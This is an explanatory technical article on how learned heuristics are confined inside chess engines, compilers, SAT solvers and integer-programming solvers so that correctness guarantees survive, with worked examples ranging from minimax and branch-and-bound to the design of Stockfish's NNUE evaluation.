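# Learned components inside classical optimizers: neural chess evaluation, learned compiler policies and learned solver heuristics

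## What chess engines, compilers and solvers guarantee, and where they guess

A chess engine is a program that chooses chess moves. A compiler translates source code into instructions that a processor can run. A SAT solver determines whether a list of logical conditions can all be met at once. An integer-programming solver finds the cheapest or most profitable plan when some of its quantities must be whole numbers. All four are classical optimizers, which are hand-written programs that search for a good or correct answer under explicit rules.

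None of the four programs can try every option, so each relies on heuristics, which are rules for making a choice that usually help but aren't proven to find the best one. Over the past decade engineers have begun to replace some of these heuristics with learned components, meaning trained models or code found by automated search. The hand-written code that remains around a learned component is its shell. The shell limits the component's choices and enforces the guarantee, a property that holds whatever the component outputs. The scope of the guarantee varies a good deal between the four programs and is narrowest in chess.

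### Chess engines

Shannon's *Programming a Computer for Playing Chess* (1950) described legal play by a machine as trivial and perfect play as impractical. A typical position offers about 30 legal moves, so one move by each side gives roughly a thousand possibilities, and a game of 40 moves gives about 10¹²⁰ variations. A machine that checked one variation every microsecond would need more than 10⁹⁰ years to choose its first move.

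An engine therefore looks only some way ahead. It builds a game tree, in which each node is a position and each branch a legal move. Where it stops, it applies an evaluation function, which scores a position without searching further. Shannon's example totals White's points and subtracts Black's. A queen is worth 9, a rook 5, a bishop or a knight 3, and a pawn 1. The king is worth 200, more than everything else on the board together, so that losing it outweighs any other gain. Each pawn with a structural weakness, such as one that stands alone, subtracts half a point from its side's total, and each move available to a side adds a tenth. Shannon described the half and the tenth as rough estimates. Nobody has found an exact evaluation function for chess, but one exists for Nim, a game in which players take matches from piles. A short calculation on the pile sizes determines exactly who wins,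 so a machine can play Nim perfectly by looking one move ahead.

The minimax rule carries the scores at the ends of the tree back to the root. A position gets the highest score among its successors if White is to move and the lowest if Black is. In Shannon's example, White has three moves, and Black's best replies to them leave White with scores of +1, −7 and −6, so White plays the first.

Alpha-beta search gets the same result with less work. It carries two bounds through the tree, one for the score that each side can already secure, and drops any branch that cannot matter given those bounds. Marsland (1986), in *A Review of Game-Tree Pruning*, works through a small tree. Suppose White is considering a move, and after one of Black's replies White can get 5 at most. The engine turns to Black's other reply and finds straight away a continuation worth 6 to White. Black would never allow that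 when a reply holding White to 5 is available, so the engine skips everything else that could follow the second reply. The whole loop looks like this:

1. Generate the legal moves.
2. Choose the order in which to try them, and perhaps drop some that look unpromising (*guess*).
3. Make each move on an internal board and return to step 1, until the search reaches its depth limit.
4. Score the position there with the evaluation function (*guess*), after following up any captures or checks that would make the score misleading (*guess*).
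5. Pass the scores back by minimax, skipping what the bounds rule out, and play the best move at the root.

A bad guess about move order only slows the search. Marsland gives an average of 35 moves per chess position, so a search four moves deep (two by each side) has 35⁴, or about 1.5 million, end positions. If the engine tries the best move first at every node, alpha-beta needs to visit only 2 × 35² − 1 = 2,449 of them, and the score at the root is the same either way. Dropping moves because they look unpromising can discard the best move, and Marsland calls the practice error-prone and dangerous. A wrong evaluation or the depth limit can also change the move played. Marsland shows a position in which Black is bound to lose the queen, but an engine searching eight moves deep puts four pawns in the way one after another, which delays the loss until just past the point where the search stops.

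A chess engine is guaranteed to play a legal move, because its move generator produces no others. How well it plays has to be tested, and developers measure its strength in Elo points, a rating computed from game results. A lead of 200 points predicts that the higher-rated engine will score about three quarters of the points in a match.

### Compilers

A compiler's output must be legal, and it must also behave like the source program on every input. Otherwise the compiler is useless, however fast its code runs.

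Most modern compilers work in stages. They first turn the source into intermediate code, a simplified language that belongs neither to the programmer nor to the processor. A series of passes then rewrites this code, each pass putting one piece of program in place of another that behaves the same but is smaller or faster. Two of the decisions along the way matter especially here:

1. Translate the source into intermediate code.
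2. For each function call, either leave the call or inline it, that is, copy the function's body to the place of the call (*guess*).
3. Simplify what results, and run the other passes.
4. Assign the program's values to registers, the processor's few fast storage slots; when the slots run out, choose which value must give up its place (*guess*).
5. Emit machine code.

Inlining, which replaces a function call with a copy of the function's body, can help or hurt. If a program calls a function that computes the area of a rectangle, always with sides 3 and 4, inlining lets the compiler replace the whole call with the number 12. But if fifty places call a long function, inlining it everywhere leaves fifty copies. *MLGO* (Trofin, Qian and colleagues, 2021) describes how LLVM, a widely used open-source compiler, made this decision with hand-written rules that engineers tuned for years. LLVM estimates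 how large the function's body would be after inlining, allowing for code that would vanish because some arguments are constants, and compares the estimate with a threshold. The threshold depends on factors such as how often the program runs that call and whether the programmer asked for inlining. Functions with a very simple structure get a bonus that favors inlining. LLVM sometimes postpones the decision because inlining the calling function into its own callers first may save more.

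Register allocation also involves choices that affect a program's speed but not its correctness. A common desktop processor has sixteen general-purpose registers, and a function may have hundreds of values in use. When a new value needs a register and none is free, the allocator can evict a value that already has one. It then assigns the evicted value another register if it can. Otherwise, it keeps the value in main memory and inserts the instructions that store it and fetch it back. Evicting a value that an inner loop reads a million times makes the program slow, but the program still computes the right result because the value comes back intact whenever it is needed.

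In both cases, the code that makes a decision is separate from the code that carries it out. Trofin and colleagues replaced only the code that makes inlining decisions and didn't change the code that performs the inlining. If the code that performs the inlining has no bugs, the compiled program computes the same results whether the compiler inlines everything, nothing or a random selection of calls.

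### SAT solvers

SAT is short for satisfiability. A SAT solver takes a list of clauses, each made of conditions joined by "or", and must either find true-or-false values for the variables that make every clause true or prove that no such values exist. Engineers use these solvers to check hardware and software designs.

Pollitt, Fleury and colleagues (2026), in *CaDiCaL 3.0*, a description of a current solver, include a small puzzle about a dress code. There are three variables, tie, shirt and hat, and four clauses:

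- no tie, or a shirt
- a tie or a shirt
- no tie, or no shirt
- a tie, a shirt or a hat

If the solver first guesses that there is a tie, the first clause requires a shirt. Wearing both makes the third clause false, which is a conflict. The solver then adds "no tie" as a new clause and withdraws its guess. The second clause now requires a shirt, and every clause is true with or without a hat.

That is conflict-driven clause learning, the method behind most modern SAT solvers, on a very small scale. The learning in the name has nothing to do with machine learning: a learned clause is a logical consequence of the clauses the solver already had. In general the loop runs as follows:

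1. Propagate: wherever all but one of the conditions in a clause have failed, make the remaining one true, and repeat.
2. If some clause is now false, trace the conflict to its causes, learn a clause that rules out that combination, and jump back to an earlier decision. If there is no decision left to undo, answer "unsatisfiable".
3. If every variable has a value, answer "satisfiable".
4. Otherwise decide: pick a variable and a value to try first (*guess*), and return to step 1.

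A SAT solver can undo several decisions at once after a conflict. *Conflict-Driven Clause Learning SAT Solvers* (Marques-Silva, Lynce and Malik, 2008) gives an example in which the solver sets x₂₁ to false in its second decision, x₃₁ to false in its third and x₁ to false in its fifth. Propagation then makes x₂ and x₃ false, which makes x₄ true. With x₄ true, x₅ must be false, and with x₂₁ also false, x₆ must be false. But one clause requires x₅ or x₆ to be true. Working backwards, the solver finds that x₄ being true and x₂₁ being false were enough to cause the conflict, so it learns the clause "x₄ is false or x₂₁ is true". It then returns to its second decision, undoing the third, fourth and fifth, and propagation there sets x₄ to false.

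The guarantee consists of soundness, which means that any answer the program gives is correct, and completeness, which means that it eventually gives an answer on every input. Marques-Silva and colleagues explain that clause learning preserves both, because each learned clause follows from the existing ones by resolution, a simple rule of logic. Adding a learned clause therefore can't make a satisfiable problem unsatisfiable. This argument doesn't depend on how the solver picks its variables, so a solver that picks them at random is just as sound.

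*G-RRM* (2026), a paper on guiding solvers with neural networks, lists what a solver guesses besides which variable to choose: which truth value to try first, when to abandon its current decisions and restart, and which learned clauses to delete before they fill the memory. Restarts and deletions need more care than the choice of variable, because a solver that always restarts too soon and deletes the clauses it learned may never get far enough to answer. Such a solver is still sound but no longer complete. Marques-Silva and colleagues describe two remedies: making each run longer than the one before, or keeping enough of the learned clauses from run to run. Either remedy belongs in the shell, where no heuristic can override it.

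VSIDS, the best-known rule for choosing variables, is deliberately crude so that it needs almost no computation, since a solver consults it constantly. It keeps one counter for each variable and another for its negation, updates them only when the solver learns a clause, and picks the variable or negation that has appeared most often.

Completeness also guarantees only an eventual answer, which may take longer than anyone will wait. CaDiCaL can return "unknown" as well as the two definite answers. On the 400 problems of the 2025 SAT Competition, Pollitt and colleagues found that CaDiCaL 3.0 solved 326 in the time allowed, its predecessor 307 and the competition's winner 340. All these solvers are complete in theory, but in practice better heuristics and simplification determine which problems get an answer.

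### Integer-programming solvers

In integer programming the rules are linear inequalities, and the solver looks for the best whole-number plan that meets them. Suppose a workshop earns 5 on each cabinet and 4 on each desk. A cabinet takes 6 hours of labour and 1 sheet of wood, a desk takes 4 hours and 2 sheets, and 24 hours and 6 sheets are available. If fractions were allowed, the best plan would be 3 cabinets and 1½ desks, for a profit of 21. The problem without the whole-number requirement is called the linear relaxation, and fast methods for solving it have existed since the 1940s. Its answer is rarely a usable plan, and rounding does not repair it. In this example, 3 cabinets and 2 desks would need 26 hours, while 3 cabinets and 1 desk would earn only 19, which is less than the best whole-number plan earns.

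The relaxation does show that no whole-number plan can earn more than 21, and branch-and-bound tightens this bound. Since half a desk is impossible, the solver splits the problem into one case with at most 1 desk and another with at least 2, and solves the relaxation of each. With at least 2 desks, the best plan is 2 cabinets and 2 desks, a whole-number plan worth 18. With at most 1 desk, the relaxation gives 3⅓ cabinets and a profit of 20⅔, so the best profit lies between 18 and 20⅔. The solver then splits the case with at most 1 desk by the number of cabinets. At most 3 cabinets gives a profit of 19, and at least 4 gives 20 with no desks. No remaining case can do better, so the upper and lower bounds are both 20, which proves the plan optimal.

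1. Take an unfinished case (*guess* which) and solve its linear relaxation.
2. Discard the case if it has no solution or if its bound is no better than the best whole-number plan so far.
3. If the solution is in whole numbers, keep it as the new best plan.
4. Otherwise choose a variable with a fractional value (*guess*) and split the case in two, rounding down on one side and up on the other.

Choosing the variable in step 4 is called branching, as is choosing a variable in a SAT solver. Whichever variable the solver picks, no whole number lies between the two sides of the split, so no valid plan is lost. The bounds are useful even when the search is far from finished. *Exact Combinatorial Optimization with Graph Convolutional Neural Networks* (Gasse, Ferroni and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of a solver stopped after an hour that can still guarantee its best plan is within 2% of the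 optimum, without knowing the optimum. A chess engine stopped in the middle of a game can't give a comparable guarantee about its move.

Alpha-beta search in chess is related to the branch-and-bound search in solvers. The Chessprogramming Wiki quotes Arthur Samuel, who wrote an early checkers program, objecting in 1967 to the name "alpha-beta heuristic". He wrote that alpha-beta was "not a heuristic at all" but a special case of branch-and-bound. His objection was fair, because both methods discard only what their bounds prove irrelevant. But a solver's linear relaxation gives a true bound on the profit, while a chess evaluation only estimates the strength of the position.

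The size of the tree depends heavily on which variables the solver branches on. There is hardly any choice with two products, but an industrial problem can have thousands of fractional variables at once. Strong branching is the rule that most consistently gives small trees. It solves the two linear programs that would result from branching on each candidate, then picks the candidate that improves the bound most. Running it at every node takes too long, so solvers use it near the start and then, as Gasse and colleagues describe, gradually switch to faster scores that experts have combined by hand.

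### Why these heuristics invited machine learning

An exact method was not a realistic replacement for the hand-written rules, because finding the best choice is often as hard as the original problem, or harder. Liberatore's *Complexity Results on DPLL and Resolution* proved that, in the simpler backtracking search from which modern SAT solvers descend, picking the variable that leads to the smallest search tree is at least as hard as deciding satisfiability. For integer programming, Gläser and Pfetsch's *On the Complexity of Finding Shortest Variable Disjunction Branch-and-Bound Proofs* (2022) showed that, unless P = NP, no fast algorithm can even estimate the size of the smallest branch-and-bound tree to within a factor of about 2^(n/2), where n is the number of variables.

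The proof starts with 2k variables that can each be 0 or 1, and requires that twice their sum equal 2k + 1. This is impossible because the left side is even and the right side odd, but branch-and-bound does not check parity and needs at least 2^(k+1) − 1 nodes to rule it out, however well it branches. The proof then combines this equation with a SAT problem that has fewer variables. If the SAT problem has no solution, the solver can refute the combined problem with a much smaller tree by branching on the SAT part alone. If it has a solution, the solver must still refute the equation, which takes the large tree. Anyone who could estimate the size of the smallest tree could therefore tell whether the SAT problem has a solution. The result concerns the worst case for plain branch-and-bound, without the additional techniques of commercial solvers. A branching rule could still do well on the problems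 people actually have, such as those of a company that plans its production every day and solves much the same problem each time.

That left heuristics, which people had been tuning by hand against whatever test cases they could manage. Much of what machine learning needs was already available. A computer can score results without human judgement by counting games won, bytes of compiled code, nodes in a tree or problems solved before the time limit. Trofin and colleagues started with code size instead of speed because size is easy to measure and has no noise. Examples are plentiful too, since engines can play each other and large companies have enormous amounts of source code to compile. The right answer, however, is usually missing. No one can say whether inlining a particular call was the optimal choice, so a compiler policy has to learn by trial and error. Strong branching is a partial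 exception, because it is slow but makes good choices that a fast network can learn to imitate. Trofin and colleagues also point out that every extra program property a hand-written rule considers adds code for someone to maintain, whereas a trained model can take in many more properties and learn which combinations matter.

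## Deciding which choices can be handed to a learned component

A learned component will sometimes choose badly, so engineers who want to keep a guarantee must give it only decisions where a bad choice can't break that guarantee. Stephenson's MIT doctoral thesis, *Automating the Construction of Compiler Heuristics Using Machine Learning* (2006), explains how to find such decisions in a compiler. Compiler writers tend to build a heuristic in two parts. One part works out which options would give correct code, and the other, which Stephenson calls the policy, picks among them for speed. The correctness part is usually easy to write because the constraints are well known, and where they aren't, the writer can rule out anything doubtful. The policy is hard to write because so many things affect speed, so Stephenson applied machine learning only to the policy.

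Stephenson's example is list scheduling, the step that puts a stretch of instructions in order. An instruction that adds two numbers can't run before the instructions that load them. The scheduler therefore keeps a list of ready instructions, those for which everything they depend on is already in the schedule. It gives each one a priority, schedules the one with the highest, and adds any newly ready instructions to the list. Even random picks from this list give a legal order, though the processor may spend much of its time waiting for data. A better policy can bring large gains. In a compiler of 750,000 lines of C, Stephenson replaced just one priority function, used for a different optimization, with a learned one, and a set of multimedia and integer programs ran about 1.2 times as fast.

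Trofin and colleagues cite Stephenson for their rule of replacing "heuristics, not semantics-preserving code". Their compiler handles the programmer's inlining instructions and all correctness questions before it runs the model, and treats the model's output as advice.

LLVM's documentation page *Machine Learning* gives two examples of decisions the model cannot make. If a programmer marks a function "no inline", the compiler does not inline calls to it. In register allocation, the allocator may not evict certain live ranges (the stretches of a program over which a value must stay available). For example, a very short live range that exists only to move a value to or from memory must have a register. The model does decide whether to inline a function when doing so makes the caller larger at first but later simplification might more than make up for it.

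The compiler also gives the model only numbers that describe the situation and gets one number back. For inlining, that number means yes or no, and for eviction it identifies a live range. The model cannot edit the program, so as long as the shell checks that the number stands for a permitted option, the worst the model can do is pick the worst permitted option.

### A worst-case test

That suggests a test for programs other than compilers. The test is to work out which properties of the program would still hold if the component always made the most harmful choice open to it. This is stricter than measuring how well the component does on typical inputs. It also requires no knowledge of the component, so the result stays the same when someone retrains it.

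The test has to cover whole runs as well as single choices. For example, a SAT solver can restart once without harm, but if it restarts after every step, it never returns an answer. The table gives the results for all four programs, ignoring bugs in the shell.

| Decision handed over | What the shell must enforce | What survives the worst choices | What can be lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compiler: whether to inline a call | Respect "no inline" marks and limit growth | The program behaves like its source | Size and speed |
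| Compiler: which value to evict | Offer only evictable live ranges | The program behaves like its source | Speed |
| SAT: which variable to set, and to what | The variable has no value yet | Soundness and completeness | An answer in reasonable time |
| SAT: when to restart, which clauses to delete | Delete only learned clauses; allow ever longer runs between restarts | Soundness; completeness only with these limits on restarts | An answer in reasonable time |
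| Integer programming: which variable to branch on | The variable has a fractional value, and the problem is bounded | The optimal plan, and valid bounds along the way | An answer in reasonable time |
| Chess: the score of a position | Keep the score out of the range for mates and tablebase wins | Legal moves, exact tablebase results, proved mates | Good moves |

### Compilers

A bad inlining policy can make a program far too large without making it incorrect. Take a program with 31 functions in which each of the first 30 calls the next one twice. Inlining every call puts 2³⁰ copies of the last function, more than a billion, into the first. The resulting program would be correct, but the compiler might never finish producing it. Trofin and colleagues therefore set a hard limit on how much the number of instructions in a compilation unit can grow, in case a policy performs badly in unforeseen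 circumstances.

The guarantee covers what the program computes but not its size or speed. This suits most users, for whom a wrong result is much worse than a slow program. But a controller with 64 kilobytes of memory can't run a 70-kilobyte program, and airbag software is useless if it responds late. Developers of such systems have to measure the finished program, because the learned component's worst choices could make it too large or too slow.

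### SAT solvers

Nieuwenhuis, Oliveras and Tinelli (2006), in *Solving SAT and SAT Modulo Theories*, describe a SAT solver as a set of rules that act on the list of values assigned so far and the set of clauses. Their Decide rule can assign either value to any unassigned variable, and it marks the assignment as a guess. The other rules can add a value only if it follows logically. They prove, rule by rule, that every value that isn't a guess follows from the clauses and the guesses made before it.

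The solver is sound regardless of the order of its guesses. It answers "unsatisfiable" only when some clause is false and the list contains no guesses. Every value in the list then follows from the clauses alone, and these values make a clause false, so no assignment can satisfy all the clauses. The solver answers "satisfiable" only when every variable has a value and no clause is false, so those values satisfy every clause.

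Completeness also requires the solver to stop. Blanchette, Fleury and colleagues (2018), in *A Verified SAT Solver Framework with Learn, Forget, Restart, and Incrementality*, checked the theory of Nieuwenhuis and colleagues with Isabelle/HOL, a program that verifies proofs mechanically, and simplified the argument for termination. Count the forced values that come before the first guess, then those between the first guess and the next, and so on. In the dress-code puzzle from the previous section, the counts develop as follows:

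| Step | Counts |
|---|---|
| Start | 0 |
| Guess a tie | 0, 0 |
| A shirt is now forced | 0, 1 |
| Conflict: withdraw the guess, "no tie" is forced | 1 |
| A shirt is forced again | 2 |
| Guess a hat | 2, 0 |

Each row comes after the one above it in dictionary order, which compares two lists at the first entry where they differ and puts a shorter list before any longer one that begins with it. Blanchette and colleagues prove that every step moves the list of counts forward in this order. There are only finitely many such lists for a fixed number of variables, so the solver must reach an answer. A bad choice of variable can force the solver through a great many lists but can't send it back to an earlier one.

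That may still take impractically long. Blanchette and colleagues show that a solver which always propagates before it guesses never learns the same clause twice. Each variable can be unnegated, negated or absent in a clause, so V variables allow 3^V different clauses. For 100 variables that is about 5 × 10⁴⁷, and the proof puts this kind of limit on the number of conflicts.

The harder part of the proof concerns clause deletion and restarts. *Verification of a DPLL Transition System in Rocq* (2026), a machine-checked proof for the older backtracking procedure, omits both, along with clause learning. In the system of Nieuwenhuis and colleagues, the solver may delete a clause only if the remaining clauses imply it. Learned clauses meet this condition, but original clauses generally don't. Without the clause "no tie, or no shirt", the solver could accept a tie with a shirt, which the dress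 code forbids. The shell must therefore keep original clauses off the list of clauses a learned component can delete.

A solver could also learn and delete the same clause forever. Solvers usually avoid this by learning a clause only when they are about to jump back after a conflict, so that each new clause comes with progress in the search.

A restart empties the list of values and sets the counts back to 0, which undoes the progress that the termination proof relies on. Nieuwenhuis and colleagues prove that making each run longer than the one before, one of the remedies from the previous section, restores termination. Because there are finitely many possible lists, the solver can take at most some number N of steps without restarting or answering. Once the shell requires runs longer than N steps, the solver has to answer before it can restart.

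Many solvers don't restart on such a schedule. The popular Luby sequence begins 1, 1, 2, 1, 1, 2, 4 and keeps returning to short runs. *Formalization of Abstract State Transition Systems for SAT* (2011) reported that no theoretical result ensured termination for frequent restarts of this kind. It proved termination for solvers that restart but never delete and for solvers that delete but never restart, provided that they learn a clause between consecutive restarts or deletions. Blanchette and colleagues later showed that it is enough for some run to eventually exceed any given length, as happens in the Luby sequence, even if short runs keep recurring. In another version of their proof, the shell counts newly learned clauses instead of steps, and the solver may delete any of its learned clauses at each restart. A learned component could then freely choose which of these clauses to delete at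 every restart, as long as the shell sets how many new clauses must be learned before the next one.

*Discovering heuristics in a complex SAT solver with large language models* lists two strategies besides branching and restarts. Rephasing changes which truth value the solver tries first, and bumping raises the scores of recently active variables or clauses. Neither needs a limit of this kind, because they affect only the order of guesses or which learned clauses the solver keeps.

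### Integer-programming solvers

A similar argument shows that branch-and-bound finds the optimum whichever fractional variable it branches on. The argument assumes exact arithmetic and a bounded problem, in which every variable has a lower and an upper limit. Here, the width of a case is the sum of the gaps between the limits of its whole-number variables. In the workshop example, the labour and wood allow at most 4 cabinets and 3 desks, so the problem starts with a width of 4 + 3 = 7.

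Once the solver has finished with a case, the best plan it holds is at least as good as every whole-number plan in that case. The proof is by induction on the width.

1. If the width is 0, each whole-number variable has only one permitted value. The relaxation either has no solution or gives a whole-number plan, so the solver can settle the case without branching.
2. If the width is greater, assume that the claim holds for all narrower cases. The solver loses nothing by discarding a case that has no solution or whose bound is no better than the best plan so far. If the relaxation's solution is in whole numbers, no plan in the case can beat it, and the solver keeps it.
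3. Otherwise the component picks a variable x with a fractional value v. Every whole-number plan has x either at most v rounded down or at least v rounded up, so it falls into exactly one of the two new cases. Both are narrower than the old one, because v lies strictly between the limits of x. By assumption, the solver ends up with a plan at least as good as any in either new case, and therefore at least as good as any in the old one.

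Applied to the whole problem, the claim means that the final plan is optimal. The proof assumes only that x has a fractional value. Every split also reduces the width by at least 1, so the tree is finite and the solver can take its cases in any order. If someone stops the solver early, its bounds are still valid, though poor branching may leave them far apart. With 50 yes-or-no variables, the tree can have up to 2⁵⁰ end cases, or about 10¹⁵.

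The shell has to check that the chosen variable is fractional. The workshop's relaxation gives 3 cabinets and 1½ desks. If a component chose to branch on cabinets, the solver would create one case with at most 3 cabinets and another with at least 4. The relaxation of the first case would again give 3 cabinets and 1½ desks. If the component kept choosing cabinets, the solver would keep getting the same case back and could run forever.

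It also matters whether the variables have upper limits, because without them branching may never end. For example, the equation 2x − 2y = 1, where x and y can be any whole numbers from 0 up, has no solution because the left side is even and the right side is odd. The relaxation starts with x = ½ and y = 0. Branching on x leads to x = 1 and y = ½, branching on y then leads to x = 1½ and y = 1, and the values keep rising forever. No branching rule, learned or hand-written, can prevent this.

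Solvers also add inequalities, called cuts, to tighten the relaxation. A learned component can safely choose among cuts that the solver has derived by a valid method. Letting it write its own cuts would be unsafe, because they might be invalid. In the workshop, "at most 3 cabinets" would remove the optimal plan, which has 4 cabinets and no desks, and the solver would then report a profit of 19 as the best possible.

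### Chess engines

A chess evaluation supplies part of the search's result. Stockfish, the leading open-source engine, has had no hand-written evaluation since version 16.1, so neural networks produce the scores that minimax compares.

One wrong number can be enough to change the move. Suppose White can play A or B. Black has two possible replies to A and only one to B, so the tree has three leaves:

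| Line | Accurate score | Network's score |
|---|---|---|
| A, then Black's first reply | +3 | +3 |
| A, then Black's second reply | +1 | +1 |
| B, then Black's only reply | 0 | +2 |

With accurate scores, A is worth +1 because Black will choose the second reply. B is worth 0, so White should play A. With the network's scores, B is worth +2, so the engine plays B. The search applied the minimax rule correctly, but to a wrong score. Some errors are harmless. If the network had scored Black's first reply to A at +8 instead of +3, the engine would still have valued A at +1. But the search does not limit the effect of an error that does reach the root.

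Evaluations also determine which lines the engine examines. The Chessprogramming wiki's *Pruning* page describes forward pruning as the risky practice of dropping moves that merely look unpromising. Futility pruning is a common form of it. In the version described on the wiki's *Futility Pruning* page, the engine adds a margin to its evaluation of a position one move before the end of the search, to allow for the largest positional gain a single move could plausibly bring. If the total doesn't exceed what the side to move can already secure elsewhere, the engine skips the remaining moves there, except captures and other forcing moves. Modern engines also do this further from the end of the search, with a margin that depends on the remaining depth.

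Suppose White has already secured +1, the margin is 2 and the network scores such a position at −3. The score plus the margin is −1, which is below +1, so the engine skips White's quiet moves. If the accurate score was 0, the sum should have been +2, and the engine would have tried those moves and perhaps found one worth +4. The network might have scored the position after that move perfectly, but the engine never reached it. Even with an accurate evaluation, the engine can miss the best line if a quiet move gains more than the margin.

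Null-move pruning relies on a different assumption. The engine lets the side to move pass and searches the result to a reduced depth. According to Stockfish's *General terms*, if that side still does well enough to cut off the search, the engine assumes it would with a real move too. The assumption fails in zugzwang, where every available move leaves the side to move worse off than passing would.

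The search rules also have to suit the evaluation. In August 2020, just after Stockfish had adopted its first neural evaluation, a developer changed the threshold for futility pruning. The developer wrote that the search was far from optimal after the "radical change to evaluation approach", especially where it uses a position's evaluation directly (the note is reproduced in Next Chess Move's *Dev Builds » 20200808-0635*, 2020). Search settings affect which move a chess engine chooses, whereas a SAT solver with a new branching rule may need new settings to run fast but still gives correct answers with the old ones.

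The engine plays only legal moves whatever the network outputs, provided it starts from a valid position. Stockfish 19, released in 2026, stops with an error message if it receives an invalid one.

Endgame tablebases, which are databases of solved positions, give the exact result with best play for positions with up to seven pieces. The network can't overrule them. Stockfish's search code reserves the most extreme scores for mates and tablebase results and clips the network's score to keep it outside that range, so the engine can't treat a high network score as a proven win.

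A forced mate also does not depend on the network if the search has proved it. Whenever the defender is to move, the engine must have tried every legal reply and found a mate after each, because a skipped reply might be the escape. It can skip moves by the attacker, since one mating move is enough. Since version 17, Stockfish has shown a line ending in checkmate whenever it announces a mate. A user can play through the line, but it covers only one of the possible defences.

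A forced mate may exist even when a chess engine's search doesn't report one. Next Chess Move's *Dev Builds » 20260810-1309* (2026) records a test of a development version of Stockfish on 6,554 positions with known forced mates. With each search limited to one million positions, the engine found a mate in 3,155 of them, or 48%, and matched the shortest known mate in 2,205. In the 3,399 positions where it found no mate, it still had to choose a move using the network's estimates.

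Confining a learned component inside a sound search therefore guarantees less in chess than in the other three programs. A SAT or integer-programming solver with a terrible branching rule is slow, but any answer it gives is right, and a compiler with a terrible policy still translates its source correctly. A chess engine with a terrible evaluation plays legal moves but loses, unless it can rely on a tablebase or a proved mate.

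## Building an evaluation fast enough for search: NNUE in chess engines

A chess engine's evaluation function limits how well it plays, and the engine calls that function constantly. With hand-written rules, Stockfish processed about 100 million positions a second, according to *The neural network of the Stockfish chess engine*, an article on the mathematics blog cp4space. Leela Chess Zero, which uses a much larger neural network, processed about 40,000. A faster evaluation lets alpha-beta search look further ahead in the same time, so a slower one has to be accurate enough to make up for the lost depth.

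Stockfish's *Useful data*, a collection of measurements by the engine's developers, reports that for small changes, running 1% faster adds about 2.1 Elo in short games and 1.4 in longer ones. Increasing the search depth from 7 to 8 gained 191 Elo, and increasing it from 17 to 18 gained 52.

A more accurate evaluation can make up for a much slower search, though. *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks* (2023) tuned two versions of Stockfish 15.1, one using a neural network and the other using the hand-written rules, to match the same opponent. The version with the network had to search about 81,000 positions per move, the other about 4.1 million. *Neural Networks for Chess* (2022) argues that a network for alpha-beta search can be much simpler than that of AlphaZero, DeepMind's game-playing program, as long as it beats the hand-written evaluation. It also has to be better by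 enough to make up for the lost speed.

### Nasu's network for shogi

The design that met this condition came from shogi, or Japanese chess. *EUNN* (Nasu, 2018) describes the evaluation that most top shogi programs used at the time. It had a learned weight for every arrangement of three pieces, and a position's score was the sum of the weights for the arrangements on the board. After a move, the program subtracted the weights of the arrangements that had disappeared and added those of the new ones, which was fast even with an enormous number of weights. But because the score was a plain sum, an arrangement counted the same in every position, even if it was useful in one and pointless in another.

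Most shogi programs with neural networks ran them on graphics processors, which are efficient only when they evaluate many positions at once. Positions are hard to batch in alpha-beta search, because the score of one often determines whether the engine searches the next. Nasu knew of no shogi program with a neural network that matched the best conventional ones, except AlphaZero, which ran on special hardware.

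Nasu's network evaluates one position at a time on an ordinary processor. It is called NNUE, the initials of "efficiently updatable neural network" in reverse. Its input is a long list of zeros and ones, each of which records whether the king is on a certain square while a certain other piece is on another. Every input has a column of weights. The first layer adds up the columns of the inputs that are 1, together with a fixed starting list b:

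v = b + Σ W(j), over every input j that equals 1

If a move leads from position p to position q, most inputs stay the same, so the program only has to adjust the old result:

v(q) = v(p) − Σ W(j) over inputs that changed from 1 to 0 + Σ W(j) over inputs that changed from 0 to 1

This applies the older shogi technique to a list of numbers instead of a single score. For an example with made-up weights and only two numbers per column, suppose v(p) is (12, −5) and a knight moves from g1 to f3. If the column for the knight on g1 is (3, 4) and the one for f3 is (7, −1), the new list is (12 − 3 + 7, −5 − 4 − 1), or (16, −10).

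The network then clips every number to the range from 0 to 1 before passing it on:

σ(z) = 0 if z ≤ 0; z if 0 < z < 1; 1 if z ≥ 1

Without this step, all the layers would amount to one big sum. Suppose one number in the list starts at −0.6 and gains 0.6 for an enemy queen near the king and another 0.6 for an enemy knight nearby. Either piece alone brings it to 0, and both together bring it to 0.6. Adding separate values for the queen and the knight could not show that the attack needs both.

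The first layer has two halves, one for each player. Each half combines the position of that player's king with the positions of all pieces other than kings. The program keeps both halves up to date and puts the half of the player to move first, so the later layers can account for whose turn it is. Both halves use the same weights, applied to the board as seen from each player's side.

Nasu chose the layer sizes so that the program would search about as many positions per second as it did with the linear evaluation. The document contains no experiments and refers readers to the results of the upcoming world championship.

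### The first chess network in numbers

Hisayori Noda, a shogi programmer also known as Nodchip, built the network into Stockfish in 2019 as a proof of concept, according to the Chess Programming Wiki's *Stockfish NNUE*. Each half has a set of inputs for each of the 64 squares the king can be on. Each set has one input for every combination of another piece's square (64) and kind (10, since it can be a pawn, knight, bishop, rook or queen of either player), plus one input left over from the shogi code. That makes 64 × (64 × 10 + 1) = 41,024 inputs per half. At most 30 of them can be 1 at any time, because a game starts with 30 pieces other than kings.

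Each half of the first layer has 256 outputs, so adding or subtracting one column of weights takes 256 additions or subtractions. The table counts the first layer's work for both halves together. The remaining layers have 512 × 32, 32 × 32 and 32 × 1 weights.

| What the program does | Columns | Additions and subtractions |
|---|---|---|
| Update after a quiet move by a piece other than a king | 4 | 1,024 |
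| Update after a capture by a piece other than a king | 6 | 1,536 |
| Update after a quiet king move | up to 30 | up to 7,680 |
| Recompute both halves from the pieces on the board | up to 60 | up to 15,360 |
| Go through every input, including the zeros | 82,048 | 21,004,288 |

A quiet move changes two inputs in each half, since the piece leaves one square and arrives on another. A capture also removes a piece, which changes a third input.

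King moves take more computation than other moves. In lucasart's forum thread *Don't understand NNUE* (2020), Noda explains that every input in a half depends on where its king stands, so when the king moves, the program has to add up that half again from the start. The other half doesn't include this king, so a quiet king move leaves it unchanged.

The later layers can't use the shortcut because their inputs may all change after a single move. The program recomputes these layers in full every time, but they have only 17,440 weights. The first layer, which takes the least computation to update, has 256 × 41,024 = 10,502,144 weights, more than 99.8% of the total.

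H. G. Muller, a chess programmer, pointed out in the same thread that the first layer works much like the piece-square tables long used in hand-written evaluations. These tables give a piece a value according to the square it stands on, and some evaluations had separate tables for different king positions. The network has 256 such sets of tables, and the small layers learn how to combine their results.

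Stockfish's developers later tested a version from August 2023 with the shortcut switched off. The engine slowed from about 1.29 million positions a second to 0.70 million on one processor core and lost about 68 Elo.

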